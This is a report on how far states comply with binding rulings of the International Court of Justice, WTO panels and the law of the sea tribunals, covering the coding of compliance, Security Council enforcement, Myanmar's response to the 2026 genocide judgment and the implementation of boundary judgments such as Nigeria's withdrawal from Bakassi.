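# Do states obey binding international rulings? The compliance record of the ICJ, the WTO and the law of the sea tribunals

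## What makes an international ruling binding, and what counts as complying?

International courts and tribunals decide legal disputes between states. Many of their decisions are binding rulings, which the state addressed has a legal duty to carry out. But no international court has a police force to enforce its rulings, so compliance depends on the losing state's own government and on any pressure from other governments. If states ever created a body that could order a halt to the training of advanced AI systems, compliance with its orders would depend on the same two things.

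Four systems matter most here. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the main judicial organ of the United Nations and can hear any kind of legal dispute between states. The World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva settles disputes about its own trade agreements through panels that it appoints for each case. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a treaty on the uses of the sea (United Nations, 1982). UNCLOS also provides for arbitration, usually by five arbitrators who sit for a single dispute.

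### Who can sue whom

Only states can be parties to a case at the ICJ, and both sides must consent to the Court's jurisdiction. The ICJ's *The Court at a glance* lists three ways to consent. Two states can agree to submit a particular dispute. A state can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, as over 300 treaties do. Or a state can file a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes with any other state that has done the same. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, reports that 75 states have such declarations.

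That number overstates the commitment, because states can attach reservations. Canada narrowed its declaration in 2023 and now requires, among other things, six months' written notice before another state sues it. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the result an effective withdrawal. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force.

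Governments can be surprised by the lawsuits that treaty clauses allow against them. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, and South Africa sued Israel in 2023 over Gaza. Both applicants relied on the Genocide Convention, although neither was the injured party. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) explains that any party to the convention can sue another because each owes its duties to all the others. Myanmar and Israel had given legally valid consent to such suits long before, when they joined the convention.

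Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the judges decide whether they have jurisdiction, even when the respondent denies having consented to it. If the respondent does not appear, the Court can still rule for the other side, but it must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

A government that joins the WTO consents to dispute settlement for the whole set of agreements and cannot block a complaint against it. Companies cannot sue, so they have to persuade a government to do it for them. States that join UNCLOS also accept compulsory procedures, but they can name the ICJ, ITLOS or arbitration as their preferred forum. If the two sides have not chosen the same one, the case goes to arbitration. States can also opt out of the compulsory procedures for a few sensitive subjects, including sea boundaries and military activities.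 Private mining contractors can appear before a special seabed chamber of ITLOS, but otherwise the litigants are nearly always states.

### Where the legal force comes from

The duty to obey a final ICJ judgment comes from Article 94(1) of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. Article 59 of the Court's Statute limits that duty to the parties and the particular case, so the judgment does not bind a third state that is doing what the Court condemned. Judgments cannot be appealed, and the International Court of Justice (2019) notes in its handbook that a judgment binds even if it awards no damages or only states the principles that the parties must then apply themselves.

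The legal force of provisional measures, the interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment, was less clear until 2001, when the Court held in the LaGrand case that they are binding. Article 41 of the Statute only empowers the Court to "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which reads more like advice than a command.

A WTO panel's report becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member, adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, since only a consensus against the report can stop it, and the winner would have to join that consensus. But an appeal suspends adoption, and the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore keep a report from becoming binding by appealing.

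UNCLOS is more direct about compliance than the ICJ Statute. Under Article 296, a decision is final and binds only the parties to the dispute, all of whom must comply with it. Under Article 290, a court or tribunal can "prescribe" provisional measures, and the parties must comply promptly. ITLOS can do this even in a case going to arbitration, before the arbitrators are in place. Article 292 covers prompt release. If a coastal state detains a foreign ship and fails to release it against a reasonable bond, the flag state can ask for an order freeing the ship and crew. The coastal state must let them go once the owner posts the bond set by the tribunal.

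The General Assembly, the Security Council and other UN bodies with the Assembly's authorisation can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question. There is no defendant, so no state has to consent to the request or obey the answer. The opinion may describe duties that states already have under treaties or customary law, but it adds no new ones. The body that asked is free to act on the opinion or not.

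Another treaty can make the Court's advisory opinion binding. Under the convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, for example, the UN and a member state that disagree about an official's immunity have agreed in advance to treat the Court's opinion as decisive. The position is less settled for the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose constitution sends disputes over its labour conventions to the Court "for decision". According to the International Labour Office's *Introductory Note* (2023), the workers' representatives used those words in July 2023 when they asked the ILO to refer a long-running dispute over the right to strike. In May 2026, the International Court of Justice concluded in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) that the convention does protect that right.

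The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike* repeats the general rule that advisory opinions are not legally binding, while Garay and colleagues hold that opinions requested by the ILO are binding because of its constitution. The words "for decision" support Garay and colleagues' view. The difference may be small in practice, because the judges left open the content, scope and conditions of the right. A government could probably accept the opinion as binding and keep most of its strike law.

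### What follows a refusal

If a state does not perform its obligations under an ICJ judgment, the formal remedy is Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. The other party may turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. The Council has never used this power. *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the ICJ* (Wiheba, 2024) describes two attempts to invoke it. Nicaragua tried after winning against the United States in 1986, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Honduras tried in 2002, ten years after a judgment on its border with El Salvador, and the Council made no recommendation.

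The veto is the usual explanation for the disuse of Article 94(2), and Garay and colleagues consider it an important one. The Honduran request suggests that it is not the whole explanation, because the Council did nothing even though neither party was a permanent member. Article 94(2) gives the Council full discretion over whether to act, and enforcing a judgment about other states' borders is rarely a priority for it.

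Lawyers also disagree about what the article covers. Article 94(1) refers to a "decision" of the Court but Article 94(2) only to a "judgment", so it is uncertain whether the Council could use the power for provisional measures. Wiheba notes that it is also unclear whether the Council would be acting under Chapter VI of the Charter, Chapter VII or Article 94(2) in its own right. This matters because a state that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on decisions under Chapter VI but may vote, and veto, under Chapter VII. The Council has occasionally mentioned the Court's orders for provisional measures in its resolutions without enforcing them, as in 1979 over the American hostages in Tehran and in 1993 over Bosnia.

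The Court itself can press a losing state to comply in only one limited way. If the state discovers a decisive new fact and applies for revision of the judgment, the Court may require it to comply first. Otherwise, the winning state must rely on diplomacy and whatever lawful countermeasures it is able to take. Garay and colleagues argue that a state owes compliance with the Court's decisions to all other states, because the Court is a substitute for war, and that any state may therefore take countermeasures against one that refuses. This is a proposed reading of the law, and it has to be reconciled with Article 59, which makes a decision binding only on the parties. They answer that only the parties must comply, but that they owe this duty to every state. Even if governments accepted this, the countermeasures that hurt would mostly come from large economies.

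The WTO has the most developed sanction of the four systems. A losing member gets a reasonable period to bring its measures into line with WTO rules. If it misses that deadline and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions to the loser, typically by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm. The winner has to carry out the retaliation itself and bear the cost of its own tariffs.

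UNCLOS has no counterpart to either remedy. No body can enforce ITLOS rulings, and the winner of an arbitration can at most take a dispute over implementation back to the arbitrators, which produces another ruling. If states obeyed mainly because of sanctions, the law of the sea tribunals should have the worst compliance record and the WTO the best.

### What counts as complying

In this report, compliance means conduct that matches what a ruling requires, whatever the state's reason for it. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* adopts a stricter definition by the legal scholar Colter Paulson, which requires the state to accept the judgment as final and to perform its obligations reasonably and in good faith. A government that denounces a judgment and then does everything it requires has complied by this report's definition, but not fully by Paulson's. The conduct definition is easier to apply,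 since good faith is hard to observe from outside, but it also gives states credit for actions that the court did not influence.

Compliance is different from implementation, which consists of the laws, orders and payments by which a state puts a ruling into effect. A state can do one without the other. In 2019 the ICJ ruled for India in a case about Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian national whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death, and required Pakistan to provide effective review of the conviction and sentence. Pakistan passed a law giving Jadhav a right to appeal, but India objected that the law created no mechanism for effective review. If India is right, Pakistan implemented the ruling but complied little with it. Webb grades the case as partial compliance.

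A ruling is effective if it solves the problem, which is a separate question from whether states comply with it. In 1997 the Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over an unfinished system of dams on the Danube, and they have negotiated on and off ever since. Both may well be complying, since they were required to negotiate but not to agree, yet the dispute remains unresolved.

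Coincidence is the hardest explanation to rule out. A state may do what a judgment requires because it was going to do so anyway, and a court that only ordered such things would have a perfect compliance rate and no influence. Coincidence is easier to rule out when a court orders payment of a specific sum. In 2018 the ICJ fixed the compensation that Nicaragua owed Costa Rica for environmental damage at $378,890.59, and Nicaragua paid it within weeks. It would not have paid that exact amount without the judgment, whereas a troop withdrawal or a change in fishing policy can have many other causes.

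Compliance has no degrees in law, and a state that carries out half of a judgment is in breach of the other half. Researchers still grade compliance, because a yes-or-no code would leave out most of what happened. Full compliance means the state did everything required, and partial compliance means it did some of it. Late compliance means it did what was required, but after the deadline or after a long refusal. Merely procedural compliance means it took the required steps without any real possibility of the result the ruling was meant to secure.

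One set of facts can fit several of these. Suppose a tribunal gives a state six months to withdraw its trawlers from a strip of sea and orders it to review the fines it imposed on foreign crews there. The government denounces the ruling. Two years later it cancels the trawlers' licences. By then most of the boats have left because the fish have gone, and a few keep fishing without licences. A review board hears all the crews' cases in one afternoon and confirms every fine.

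| What the coder checks | Likely grade |
| --- | --- |
| The licences, at the six-month deadline | None |
| The licences, after two years | Late |
| The boats still fishing in the strip | Partial |
| Whether the review took place | Full |
| Whether the review could have changed a fine | Merely procedural |
| Whether the government accepted the ruling as final | None |

None of these coders has made a mistake, but they haven't asked why the boats left, which is what someone interested in the tribunal's influence would most want to know.

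In published studies, researchers make the same kind of choice when they code compliance, often on thin evidence. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in five annual instalments. Webb counts this as full compliance, citing a report that Uganda had paid the first instalment. Webb also counts a judgment about the Silala river as full compliance, because Chile and Bolivia said they accepted it. Both gradings are defensible, but a stricter coder would have marked Uganda "too early to tell" and asked what the Silala judgment required either state to do.

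## How often do states carry out final judgments of the International Court of Justice?

States have carried out most final judgments of the ICJ at least in part, and few governments have refused outright. It is much harder to say how many complied fully. Researchers have studied small, overlapping sets of cases, and their findings range from full compliance with fewer than half of the judgments to almost no non-compliance.

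### Open refusals and how they ended

Open refusal is the easiest form of non-compliance to count. Paulson (2004) reports, in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, that the legal scholar Jonathan Charney found four cases of non-compliance in the Court's first four decades. In *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004), which covers a longer period, Constanze Schulte also found four: the Corfu Channel, Fisheries Jurisdiction, Tehran hostages and Nicaragua cases. Schulte counted only states that "openly and willfully" disregarded a judgment (quoted in Garay et al.), and added that even in these cases, later compliance or changes in law and politics reduced the damage to some extent.

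In 1949, in the Corfu Channel case, the Court held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. It ordered Albania to pay £843,947, and Albania refused. Britain then blocked the return of Albanian gold that German troops had looted during the war and the Allies had recovered. In 1992, after communist rule in Albania had ended, the two governments agreed that Albania would pay $2 million and Britain would release the gold. They carried out the deal in 1996. The award had lost most of its value to inflation by then, but Paulson treats the dispute as resolved.

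Iceland never complied with the Court's 1974 judgments in the Fisheries Jurisdiction cases. Britain and West Germany had sued after Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles in 1972. Iceland refused to take part in the proceedings, and the Court ruled that it could not unilaterally shut out British and West German boats. In 1975 Iceland extended the zone again, to 200 miles. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, but gave up in 1976 and soon claimed a 200-mile zone of its own. UNCLOS, adopted in 1982, allows every coastal state to claim a zone of that size.

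Iran also stayed away when the United States sued it over the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. In May 1980 the Court ordered Iran to free the hostages, hand back the embassy and pay reparation. Iran released the last 52 hostages in January 1981 but has never handed back the embassy. Algeria brokered the deal for the hostages' release, under which the United States unfroze Iranian assets and dropped its claim at the Court.

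Albania eventually settled because it wanted its gold and Iran because it wanted its money, while Iceland held out until the law changed. The fourth refusal, by the United States after it lost to Nicaragua in 1986, was the last that Schulte counted.

### Grading the rest

Many losing governments neither refuse outright nor do everything the judgment requires, so a count of open refusals misses much of the noncompliance. Paulson looked at 14 final judgments from 1989 to March 2004 and concluded that full compliance had fallen from 80% in 1946–1987 to 60% in 1987–2004. Paulson used the strict definition that Webb later adopted, which requires a state to accept the judgment as well as carry it out. But where information was scarce and nobody had complained in public, Paulson assumed compliance. It is hard to say whether this assumption raises the rate more than the strict definition lowers it.

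The drop from 80% to 60% is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. Webb lists the judgments from this period that met with less compliance. That leaves eight or nine of Paulson's 14 with full compliance, depending on whether the Avena judgment, which was new in 2004, counts against the United States. If the true rate had stayed at 80%, chance would produce nine or fewer out of 14 about 13% of the time, and eight or fewer about 4% of the time.

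Late compliance further weakens the case for a decline. El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border in 2006, and in the same year Nigeria agreed to leave territory that the Court had awarded to Cameroon. By 2004 Nigeria had had only two years to comply, while the losers of the early cases had had decades. If both cases count as compliance, the total for 1987–2004 rises to ten or eleven out of 14 (71% to 79%), and most of the decline disappears.

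Other researchers examined many of the same judgments and were more positive. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, looked at the judgments since *Nicaragua* in which the winner had alleged non-compliance, where the record should be worst. Llamzon nevertheless concluded that almost all of the Court's decisions had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance", but gave no percentage.

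In *Why Comply?*, Jones (2012) examined judgments on the merits from 1986 to 2010 and found no direct non-compliance. Jones left out four judgments whose outcome was still unclear and 18 cases in which the Court had dismissed the claim or imposed no duty. The result depends mostly on the definition of direct non-compliance, which covers only states that reject a judgment completely and never relent. It excludes governments that promise to comply and then do nothing, and those that hold out for years before giving in.

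Libya's case shows the difference between Paulson's and Jones's standards. Libya rejected the 1994 judgment that gave the Aouzou Strip to Chad, then withdrew its troops within months, but reports of a continuing Libyan presence followed. Paulson judged Libya's compliance less favorably for this, although by Jones's standard Libya was never directly non-compliant.

Judges of the Court have offered looser estimates. Joan Donoghue said in 2014 that states had complied with "perhaps three-fourths" of the judgments, depending on how one categorises them. In 2018 the Court's president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, called compliance "nearly total", apart from certain delays.

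### One set of judgments, several rates

Webb's count is the newest and runs to mid-2024. Of 20 final judgments over about a decade, Webb grades five as full compliance, four as partial and four as none, and classes five more as imposing no obligation. That adds up to 18, and Webb names only three judgments with no compliance. Twelve named judgments therefore required a state to do something:

- Full: Nicaragua's withdrawal of troops from Costa Rican territory (2015) and its payment to Costa Rica (2018), the Preah Vihear temple dispute between Cambodia and Thailand (2013), Uganda's reparations (2022) and the Silala river (2022).
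- Partial: Peru and Chile's sea boundary (2014), Pakistan's treatment of Kulbhushan Jadhav (2019) and two judgments between Nicaragua and Colombia (2022 and 2023).
- None: Japan's Antarctic whaling (2014), Kenya's sea boundary with Somalia (2021) and American compensation for frozen Iranian assets (2023).

Two of these were still pending when Webb graded them. Uganda had paid one of its five instalments, and the United States and Iran had had only a few months to agree on a sum. The table shows the compliance rate under different coding rules.

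| Coding rule | Judgments obeyed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only full compliance counts | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Only full counts, pending cases left out | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Partial compliance counts as half | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Partial compliance counts | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Partial counts, pending cases left out | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Partial counts, and so do the five judgments with no obligation | 14 of 17 | 82% |

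So the same dozen judgments can support Donoghue's three-quarters or a figure barely half as high.

Some of Webb's grades are also open to argument. The whaling judgment ended one Japanese research programme, and Japan then started another. Webb counts this as no compliance, but a coder who considered only the old programme would count it as full compliance. In the 2023 case the Court rejected Nicaragua's claims, so Colombia had little or nothing to carry out. Grading Japan as fully compliant and dropping the 2023 case would raise the strict rate from 42% to 55%. Webb also cites a news article dated 2011 as evidence that Thailand and Cambodia accepted the 2013 judgment.

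### What predicts compliance?

Shigeru Oda, who sat on the Court for more than 25 years, thought that compliance depended mainly on consent. He expected states to obey when both sides had agreed to bring the particular dispute. He thought a state brought to court under an old treaty clause or standing declaration would object to the Court's jurisdiction and then ignore the judgment.

Llamzon tested this idea and found that how a case reached the Court is a poor predictor of compliance. Several of the troubled judgments of the 1990s support this finding, since El Salvador and Honduras, Libya and Chad, and Hungary and Slovakia had all agreed to go to the Court. In Llamzon's view, states mostly comply because the Court's decisions carry authority and create a political inertia that is hard to reverse. Llamzon also speculates that the Court became more careful about accepting jurisdiction after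 the Nicaragua case, which would have kept out some of the cases where states were most likely to refuse to comply.

Appearing in court looks like a better predictor of compliance. Paulson found that willingness to appear "relates directly to compliance", and all four refusals to comply that Schulte identified fit this pattern. Albania did not take part in the proceedings on compensation, Iceland and Iran never appeared, and the United States withdrew before the merits phase. Kenya boycotted the hearings in its case with Somalia and then rejected the judgment.

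But staying away is probably more a symptom of non-compliance than a cause, because a government that has already decided to ignore an unfavourable judgment has little reason to argue its case. It is also an imperfect symptom. Charney counted some form of non-appearance or non-participation in ten of 28 significant cases up to 1987, although several of those ended without a judgment on the merits.

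Jones proposes four influences on whether states comply: outside pressure, the parties' own need for a settlement, the content of the judgment and domestic politics. Serbia is an example of outside pressure. In 2007 the Court ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide in Bosnia and had to hand over suspects to the UN war crimes tribunal. The European Union made their arrest a condition of closer ties. Serbia arrested the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in 2008 and the general Ratko Mladić in 2011, and became a candidate for EU membership in 2012. Serbia did what the judgment required, but the prospect of membership may have mattered far more than the Court's ruling.

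Jones identified these influences from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so they are more useful for listing what to consider than for predicting whether a state will comply. The effect of outside pressure is especially hard to judge, because other governments push harder when they expect resistance.

Webb gives more weight to a country's own courts. In both Italy and the United States, courts stopped another part of the state from complying. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to stop such claims, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court ruled that the victims' right of access to justice prevailed. Germany sued again in 2022, and Italy responded by creating a fund to compensate the victims. In the United States, President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect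 to the Avena judgment, which required a review of the convictions of Mexican nationals on death row, but the Supreme Court held that the ICJ's reading of the treaty did not bind American courts.

Vague wording can also make it easier for a reluctant government to avoid complying. In its 2022 judgment, the court ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaragua's waters. Colombian representatives replied that the judges "never ordered us to leave", and Colombia claimed its navy could stay.

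### The Myanmar judgment of November 2026

Myanmar is now the hardest test of compliance with a final judgment in many years. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on 19 November, the International Court of Justice for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar's forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population during military operations in 2017, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an unofficial guide to the judgment. The Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

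The judges also found, by 11 to four, that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible and, by 14 to one, that it had not passed the laws the Genocide Convention requires. They rejected The Gambia's claim on incitement by 14 to one. The six judges in the minority on genocide accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the operations, so the evidence did not prove an intent to destroy the group.

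The orders are unusually broad. Myanmar must:

- end continuing breaches of the convention and guarantee that they will not happen again
- investigate the people reasonably suspected of involvement and, where warranted, prosecute and punish them
- change its law to meet the convention's requirements
- let displaced Rohingya return safely, restore or replace their property, help find the missing and provide rehabilitation for survivors
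- protect the Rohingya from discrimination and persecution
- pay compensation for harm that these steps do not repair
- report to the Court within two years on what it has done and how much compensation it proposes.

The reporting duty matters because the Court has no regular system for checking what states do after a final judgment. Myanmar will report on itself, but it will have to propose compensation, and The Gambia can contest that proposal.

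Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" the next day, AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). On 25 November, President Min Aung Hlaing said that Myanmar "would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate", but promised to take actions "appropriate for a responsible country". He did not specify which requirements he meant, according to Chronicle.lu's *Myanmar Says It Will Not Fully Comply With ICJ Genocide Orders* (2026).

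Researchers could already disagree about how to classify this response. Myanmar is failing to comply by Paulson's definition, because its government does not accept the judgment, but not by Jones's, because the president has left room for some compliance. A researcher interested only in conduct would want to see the report due in November 2028, although the order to end continuing breaches already applies.

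Myanmar also shows that appearing before the Court does not reliably predict compliance. It sent two ministers and a team of foreign lawyers to The Hague, then rejected the result. Jones's factors predict this response better, since Jones expects defiance when a judgment threatens a regime. Min Aung Hlaing commanded the army in 2017, and an honest investigation would have to include him. New legislation or a modest compensation proposal would be less dangerous for him, so partial compliance, limited to the less threatening orders, looks more likely than full compliance or complete refusal.

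France announced on 21 November that it would seek a Security Council meeting. Its foreign ministry pointed out that the Council may take measures to enforce the Court's rulings (The Jerusalem Post, *France seeks UN Security Council meeting over Myanmar rejection of ICJ ruling*, 2026). Any Council member can ask for a meeting, but Article 94(2) of the UN Charter leaves it to the other party to the case, here The Gambia, to seek enforcement.

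On 7 December the Security Council held its first open briefing on Myanmar since April 2024, and the same day the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva called on Myanmar to comply with the judgment, according to AsiaOne's *UN rights council calls on Myanmar to comply with UN court* (2026). The Human Rights Council cannot compel a state to comply. In the Security Council, Britain and France pressed for a discussion of the judgment while China and Russia defended Myanmar's government, Radio Free Asia (2026) reported in Burmese. Either China or Russia could veto an enforcement resolution, so the Security Council will probably not adopt one soon.

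### Letting every state enforce

Garay and colleagues wrote their proposal for enforcement by all states before the Myanmar judgment, but they designed it for this kind of deadlock. The proposal rests partly on the more modest claim that the Court can authoritatively identify duties that a state owes to everyone, such as the duty not to commit genocide. It also rests on the bolder claim that obeying the Court is itself such a duty, whatever the case is about, because the Court is a substitute for war. For readers who doubt the bolder claim, they offer a narrower version based on the UN Charter. Every member has joined a treaty that makes the ICJ the UN's principal judicial organ, so members owe compliance to one another.

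If either version holds, any UN member could take countermeasures against a state that defies a judgment. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, such as freezing another state's assets, but is lawful as a response to that state's breach. It must be non-violent, reversible and proportionate, and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance. The bolder claim covers final judgments and provisional measures, but not advisory opinions, which do not settle a dispute between states.

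Garay and colleagues also want UN bodies to act, for example by denying a defiant state some benefits of membership or blocking the election of its nominees to the Court. They even propose suspending or expelling the state from the UN. But the Charter requires a Security Council recommendation for both, and a permanent member can veto that too.

The paper answers four objections, one of which is that the proposal conflicts with the legal texts. It reads Article 59 of the Court's Statute as settling only who must obey a judgment. Article 94(2) of the Charter names only the Security Council as an enforcer, but the paper replies that the Council "may" act, which does not exclude others. The US Supreme Court has called Article 94(2) the sole remedy for non-compliance, which the paper takes to mean only that the Charter itself provides no other. The argument about Article 94(2) is fairly strong,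 because the winning state can already take countermeasures without going to the Council, but it does not prove that every other state can do so too.

Critics might also fear chaos if nearly two hundred governments could punish each other in the Court's name. Garay and colleagues respond that states would have a right but no duty to act, would have to wait for a ruling, and would have to keep their combined measures proportionate. They add that defiance does only a "relatively mild" injury to states outside the case, so those states could take only modest measures. Earlier in the article, however, they call the injury to the Court "significant" and say that the response must be strong enough to restore compliance. These positions are hard to reconcile, because measures proportionate to a mild injury are unlikely to move a government that is determined to resist, and allowing stronger ones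 would renew the worry about chaos.

The new right would also favor strong states, which could use it more effectively than weak ones and would presumably use it against their rivals and spare their friends. Garay and colleagues point out that weaker states are increasingly bringing and winning cases, and could pool their measures. They also think that imperfect enforcement is better than none. That is reasonable when the defiant state is small, but a coalition of small economies would struggle to put much pressure on a large one.

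The last objection is a general distrust of giving an international court more power. They reply that a world that has outlawed war needs another way to settle disputes, and that strengthening the Court is more feasible than building a global democracy. They leave aside the larger debate about international government.

The proposal would probably change the law more than it would change practice. Governments can already lawfully hurt a state that ignores the Court by withholding arms, aid and most other favours. Britain's suspension of 30 arms export licences for Israel in 2024, one of the article's examples, probably needed no new legal theory. In the Myanmar case, the Genocide Convention already gives every party a legal interest, and Western governments had imposed sanctions on Myanmar's generals long before the judgment. A new right to take countermeasures would achieve little there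 unless China and Thailand, which are among Myanmar's largest trading partners, wanted to use it.

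## How are boundary judgments put into effect?

A boundary judgment describes a line using coordinates, rivers, hills and old treaties. To put it into effect, the losing state has to withdraw its troops, police and officials. Surveyors have to find the line on the ground and mark it, usually with concrete pillars. The two governments also have to decide whether people who now live on the wrong side become foreigners, and whether they keep their land.

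The ICJ does almost nothing itself to carry out its boundary judgments. Those that work usually do so because the two governments have set up an arrangement to carry them out, often with UN help. Under the most elaborate arrangement so far, Nigeria withdrew from Bakassi, a swampy peninsula in the Gulf of Guinea with valuable oil and fishing waters nearby.

### How Nigeria gave up Bakassi

Cameroon sued Nigeria in 1994 after years of border clashes. About 37,500 people lived on the Bakassi peninsula and about 60,000 in the disputed area around Lake Chad, according to figures Llamzon takes from Nigeria's pleadings. In October 2002 the Court awarded Cameroon the peninsula and the Lake Chad boundary it had asked for, and gave Nigeria some land elsewhere. It told both states to withdraw their forces and officials "expeditiously and without condition".

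Nigeria's government accepted the parts of the judgment it liked and called the rest unacceptable. It argued that it could not give up Bakassi until Nigeria's legislatures had amended the constitution, which lists the national territory. President Olusegun Obasanjo said, "What may be legally right may not be politically expedient". Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, said that he and Obasanjo had promised UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan a month before the judgment to respect it. Nigeria denied making the promise. Britain, France and the United States pressed Nigeria to comply, though Britain soon softened its tone, which Llamzon thinks may reflect a fear of war.

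The two presidents then asked the UN for help, and in November 2002 it set up the Cameroon–Nigeria Mixed Commission under the UN's envoy for West Africa. The Commission let the governments start with the easier places. Nigeria left the Lake Chad villages in December 2003, and the two sides exchanged land further south by July 2004. But Nigeria missed a September 2004 deadline for leaving Bakassi.

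On 12 June 2006, Annan brought Obasanjo and Biya together at Greentree, an estate near New York. In the Greentree Agreement, Nigeria recognised Cameroon's sovereignty over Bakassi and undertook to withdraw its troops within 60 days, or 90 at most. Cameroon promised not to expel the Nigerians living there or make them change nationality, and to respect their land rights and let them go on fishing. Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the UN signed as witnesses and sat with the two parties on a committee to monitor the agreement and settle disputes about it.

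Nigeria withdrew its troops from the Bakassi peninsula in August 2006 and handed over the north to Cameroon. Nigerian police and civil administration stayed in the west for another two years. In 2007 Nigeria's Senate declared the handover illegal because it had never approved the agreement, and in July 2008 a federal court ordered a pause. The government went ahead anyway and transferred the rest of the peninsula on 14 August 2008. (The Italian and American governments, by contrast, deferred to their courts in other cases.) For the next five years Cameroon had to apply special rules to Nigerian residents, including easier passage to and from Nigeria. Those rules ended in August 2013, and Cameroon has governed Bakassi under its ordinary law since then.

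It is hard to say which of these steps mattered most. Nigeria kept Bakassi for almost four years despite a binding judgment, a UN commission and diplomatic pressure. It left two months after signing the Greentree Agreement, which suggests that the agreement was important. The agreement gave Nigeria a grace period and guarantees for its nationals, and it gave Cameroon a fixed date for withdrawal, with four powerful witnesses. The Court had ordered Nigeria to withdraw without condition, so Cameroon in effect secured compliance by accepting conditions that the Court had not required.

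But in May 2006 the Senate rejected a constitutional amendment that would have let Obasanjo run for a third term. An unpopular concession was less politically risky for a departing president than for one seeking re-election, and this may explain the timing as well as anything in the agreement does.

### Marking the last few kilometres

The Mixed Commission is still working on the land boundary, 24 years after the judgment. By April 2013 experts had already agreed where to put the pillars for 95% of the boundary they had assessed, according to UN News' *UN-backed panel on Cameroon-Nigeria border demarcation concludes latest session* (2013). The remaining stretches have taken longer than all the others combined.

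Some of the delay comes from the judgment's wording. In 2022 the two delegations still interpreted it differently at Rhoumski, Pillar 8 and Koja (PRNigeria, 2022), and the Commission agreed to ask the ICJ to clarify the wording. It later dropped that plan and told its surveyors to settle the three places "in a pragmatic way", according to UNOWAS, the UN's office for West Africa and the Sahel. That is probably quicker than another case in The Hague, but the final border may differ slightly from the line the judges intended. If both governments agree to the change, neither has reason to complain of a breach.

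The work can also be dangerous. UNOWAS mentions security problems in areas that the jihadist group Boko Haram used to occupy, and in January 2017 gunmen killed five people working with a UN team on the border. Despite this, contractors had put up another 327 pillars in the Alantika mountains by 2022.

Cameroon and Nigeria missed a target of finishing the demarcation by the end of 2025, and UNOWAS's *Cameroon and Nigeria join forces to finalize their common border* gives a new target of the end of 2027. In an interview in September 2026, the head of Nigeria's boundary commission, Adamu Adaji, said the work was nearing completion (The Nigerian Observer, *24 years after ICJ ruling, Nigeria-Cameroon border demarcation nears completion*, 2026). That may well be true, but officials have been saying similar things for over a decade.

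The location of a boundary pillar can determine which country's law applies to residents. allAfrica reported that the exact line was in dispute in about 30 villages. *Nigeria, Cameroun demarcate boundary*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), describes a ceremony at which Cameroon's justice minister told Cameroonians who would end up in Nigeria to obey Nigerian law or move. The Greentree Agreement included protections for Nigerians in Bakassi, but many left, and some spent years in makeshift camps on the Nigerian side.

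After the Court divided the border pockets between El Salvador and Honduras in 1992, the two states had to settle the status of about 15,000 people living there. El Salvador wanted them to have dual nationality, but Honduras's constitution forbade it and also barred foreigners from owning land within 40 kilometres of the border. Llamzon reports that the two states agreed only in 1998 to let residents choose their nationality and keep the rights they had already acquired. Both governments had accepted the judgment immediately, so much of the delay came from practical problems rather than defiance.

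### Libya's quick exit from the Aouzou Strip

Libya took less than four months to leave a much larger territory. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad the whole Aouzou Strip, 114,000 square kilometres of desert that Libya had occupied since 1973. Libya at first rejected the judgment and reportedly sent more troops. After a month of talks, Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, changed his position, and in April the two states told the UN that they had agreed on how to carry out the judgment.

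At the request of Chad and Libya, the Security Council sent a 15-member observer group in May to watch the Libyan withdrawal. The last Libyan forces left on 30 May. With observers there, Chad did not have to take Libya's word that its forces had gone, and Libya had neutral witnesses if Chad later claimed that Libyan soldiers were still there. The group was not sent to force Libya out and could not have done so.

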